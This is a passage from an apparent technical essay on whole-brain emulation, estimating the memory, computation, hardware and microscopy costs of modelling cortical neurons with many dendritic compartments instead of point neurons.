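On a simple count, compartments add much less to memory than to arithmetic. If each synapse takes 12 bytes to store its target, strength and delay, the cortex's synapses fill 1.8 petabytes. Each compartment might have ten changing quantities and ten fixed ones, such as channel densities, stored at 4 bytes each. Giving every cortical cell 200 such compartments would add 0.26 petabytes, and recording which compartment each synapse belongs to would add another 0.15. The total rises by less than a quarter, to about 2.2 petabytes, while the arithmetic rises 2,400-fold. El Capitan, a supercomputer that Zanichelli and colleagues use as a reference, has 5.4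 petabytes of memory.

Golosio and colleagues find that connections take up most of the memory in their point-neuron simulations, and they expect the same with multicompartment neurons. Cremonesi and Schürmann, however, predict that a detailed cell takes about 39 times as much memory as its point-neuron version, and about 9 times as much as a cell in the random network, which has more connections. Twenty numbers per compartment may therefore be far too few for a model with many kinds of channel.

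Moving the data is a bigger problem than storing it. Cremonesi and Schürmann predict that simulating the detailed cell requires moving about 450 times as much data per simulated millisecond as simulating its point-neuron version. Keeping a cell's data in the small, fast memory next to the processor reduces this data movement, but that memory can hold only a few detailed cells.

Hardware trends make the problem worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has improved about 3-fold every two years, while the rate at which processors can read memory has improved 1.6-fold. Over ten years, that amounts to about 240-fold and 10-fold. Arithmetic for compartments will keep getting faster, but a detailed emulation will benefit fully only if it can avoid reading each cell's data from main memory at every step.

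Some memory savings in current simulations would not help an emulation. Feng and colleagues can regenerate a neuron's synapses from a random seed whenever it fires instead of storing them, and in tests this and a compressed index cut memory use to 22 percent. Regeneration works because the connections were random, but an emulation has to store the connections of the particular brain it copies. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom made the same objection to a 2005 simulation of $10^{11}$ neurons, which also regenerated its synapses and took 50 days to simulate one second.

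### Smaller steps and cheaper substitutes

The compartment term in the formula is inversely proportional to the time step. If calcium and sodium channels require steps a quarter as long, the compartments need four times as much computation, and the four cases become about 1, 6, 490 and 9,700. For some point neurons, software can avoid time steps altogether by calculating exactly when the next event will matter. Zanichelli and colleagues note that Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to simulate this way because their voltages and channels change continuously.

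A learned substitute could avoid most of this computation. The network by Spieler and colleagues matched a detailed layer 5 model with fewer than 10,000 parameters. As a rough estimate, assuming one multiplication and one addition per parameter per millisecond, it takes at most about 20,000 operations per millisecond, compared with 240,000 for 200 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments. Using it for the thick-tufted cells alone would bring the total to about 11 times that of a point-neuron emulation, instead of 120 times.

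The saving in computation matters only on the gate reading, and a two-compartment model would save even more there. Training the networks also takes computation. The builders of an emulation couldn't train a separate network for each of 800 million cells, so they would have to train one for each cell type and adjust it for differences between individual cells.

Special hardware could also limit the computing time that extra compartments add. Cremonesi and Schürmann describe Spikey, a chip that represents neurons with analogue circuits and runs about a thousand times faster than the brain. An extra compartment in such a circuit would take up more chip area but not necessarily more time, because all the voltages would change at once. The number of connections is again the difficulty. Hala Point, a large system of brain-inspired digital chips, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses,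 according to Zanichelli and colleagues. It would take 14 such systems to match the cortex's neuron count, but about 1,200 to match its synapse count.

### Measuring what the wiring diagram leaves out

A detailed wiring map contains some of the data needed for a compartment model. Electron microscope images show the shape of each dendrite and where each synapse sits on it, so a modeller can divide the cell into compartments without further measurements. But Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the images contain little information about which receptors a synapse has or how ion channels are distributed. Two dendrites with the same shape can couple very differently if one has more HCN channels and leaks more.

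The list of missing molecules for apical coupling is fairly short. It includes NMDA receptors, the calcium channels near the fork, HCN channels, the potassium channels that end a calcium spike, and metabotropic receptors for glutamate and acetylcholine. Each comes in several types. Expansion microscopy, which swells tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, can show such molecules with coloured labels. Zanichelli and colleagues cite 2020 work that imaged up to 15 labelled targets.

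Labelling in more colours increases the volume of imaging data. They estimate that imaging a human brain in greyscale at 10 nm resolution within a year would produce about 600 terabits per second, and that 30 colours would produce 30 times as much. Compression could reduce these rates to about 5 and 140 terabits per second, which they consider manageable with enough investment. Without compression, a year of 30-colour imaging would produce about 70 zettabytes, more than four times the 16 zettabytes they give for the world's digital storage in 2025. Schons says an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels.

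These measurements would add to the cost of the wiring diagram, which is already far higher than the cost of the computer. Schons extrapolates that the first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion, even if software does nearly all the checking that people now do by hand. Zanichelli and colleagues put a typical leading supercomputer at about $600 million. Both figures could change a great deal, but a builder who could afford the wiring diagram could probably afford the computing for two compartments per layer 5 cell many times over.

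Builders could save money by measuring types of cell instead of individual cells. The two-compartment model has about 30 parameters, and if all thick-tufted cells in an area could share them, a few well-studied examples would be enough. Measuring ten channel densities in each of 200 compartments for every cell would produce 2,000 numbers per cell, or 1.6 trillion for the thick-tufted cells alone. Nobody knows how much these cells differ within one person, or whether the differences affect coupling.

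Researchers may also be able to infer function from structure. Zanichelli and colleagues describe experiments in the mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength, so an image could replace an electrical recording. An equivalent rule for dendrites would predict channel densities from a cell's shape, position and a few labels. To find one, researchers would need images and electrical recordings from the same cells.

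Even with a complete map of the channels, builders would still need to test the model. Different combinations of channel densities can produce the same recorded behaviour, and a combination that works in one condition may fail in another. Builders can compare a model of rat cells with the 1999 experiment, but for human cells they have only recordings from surgically removed tissue, which may understate the coupling. A human emulation with 200 compartments per cell could therefore have the wrong strength of coupling without its builders knowing.
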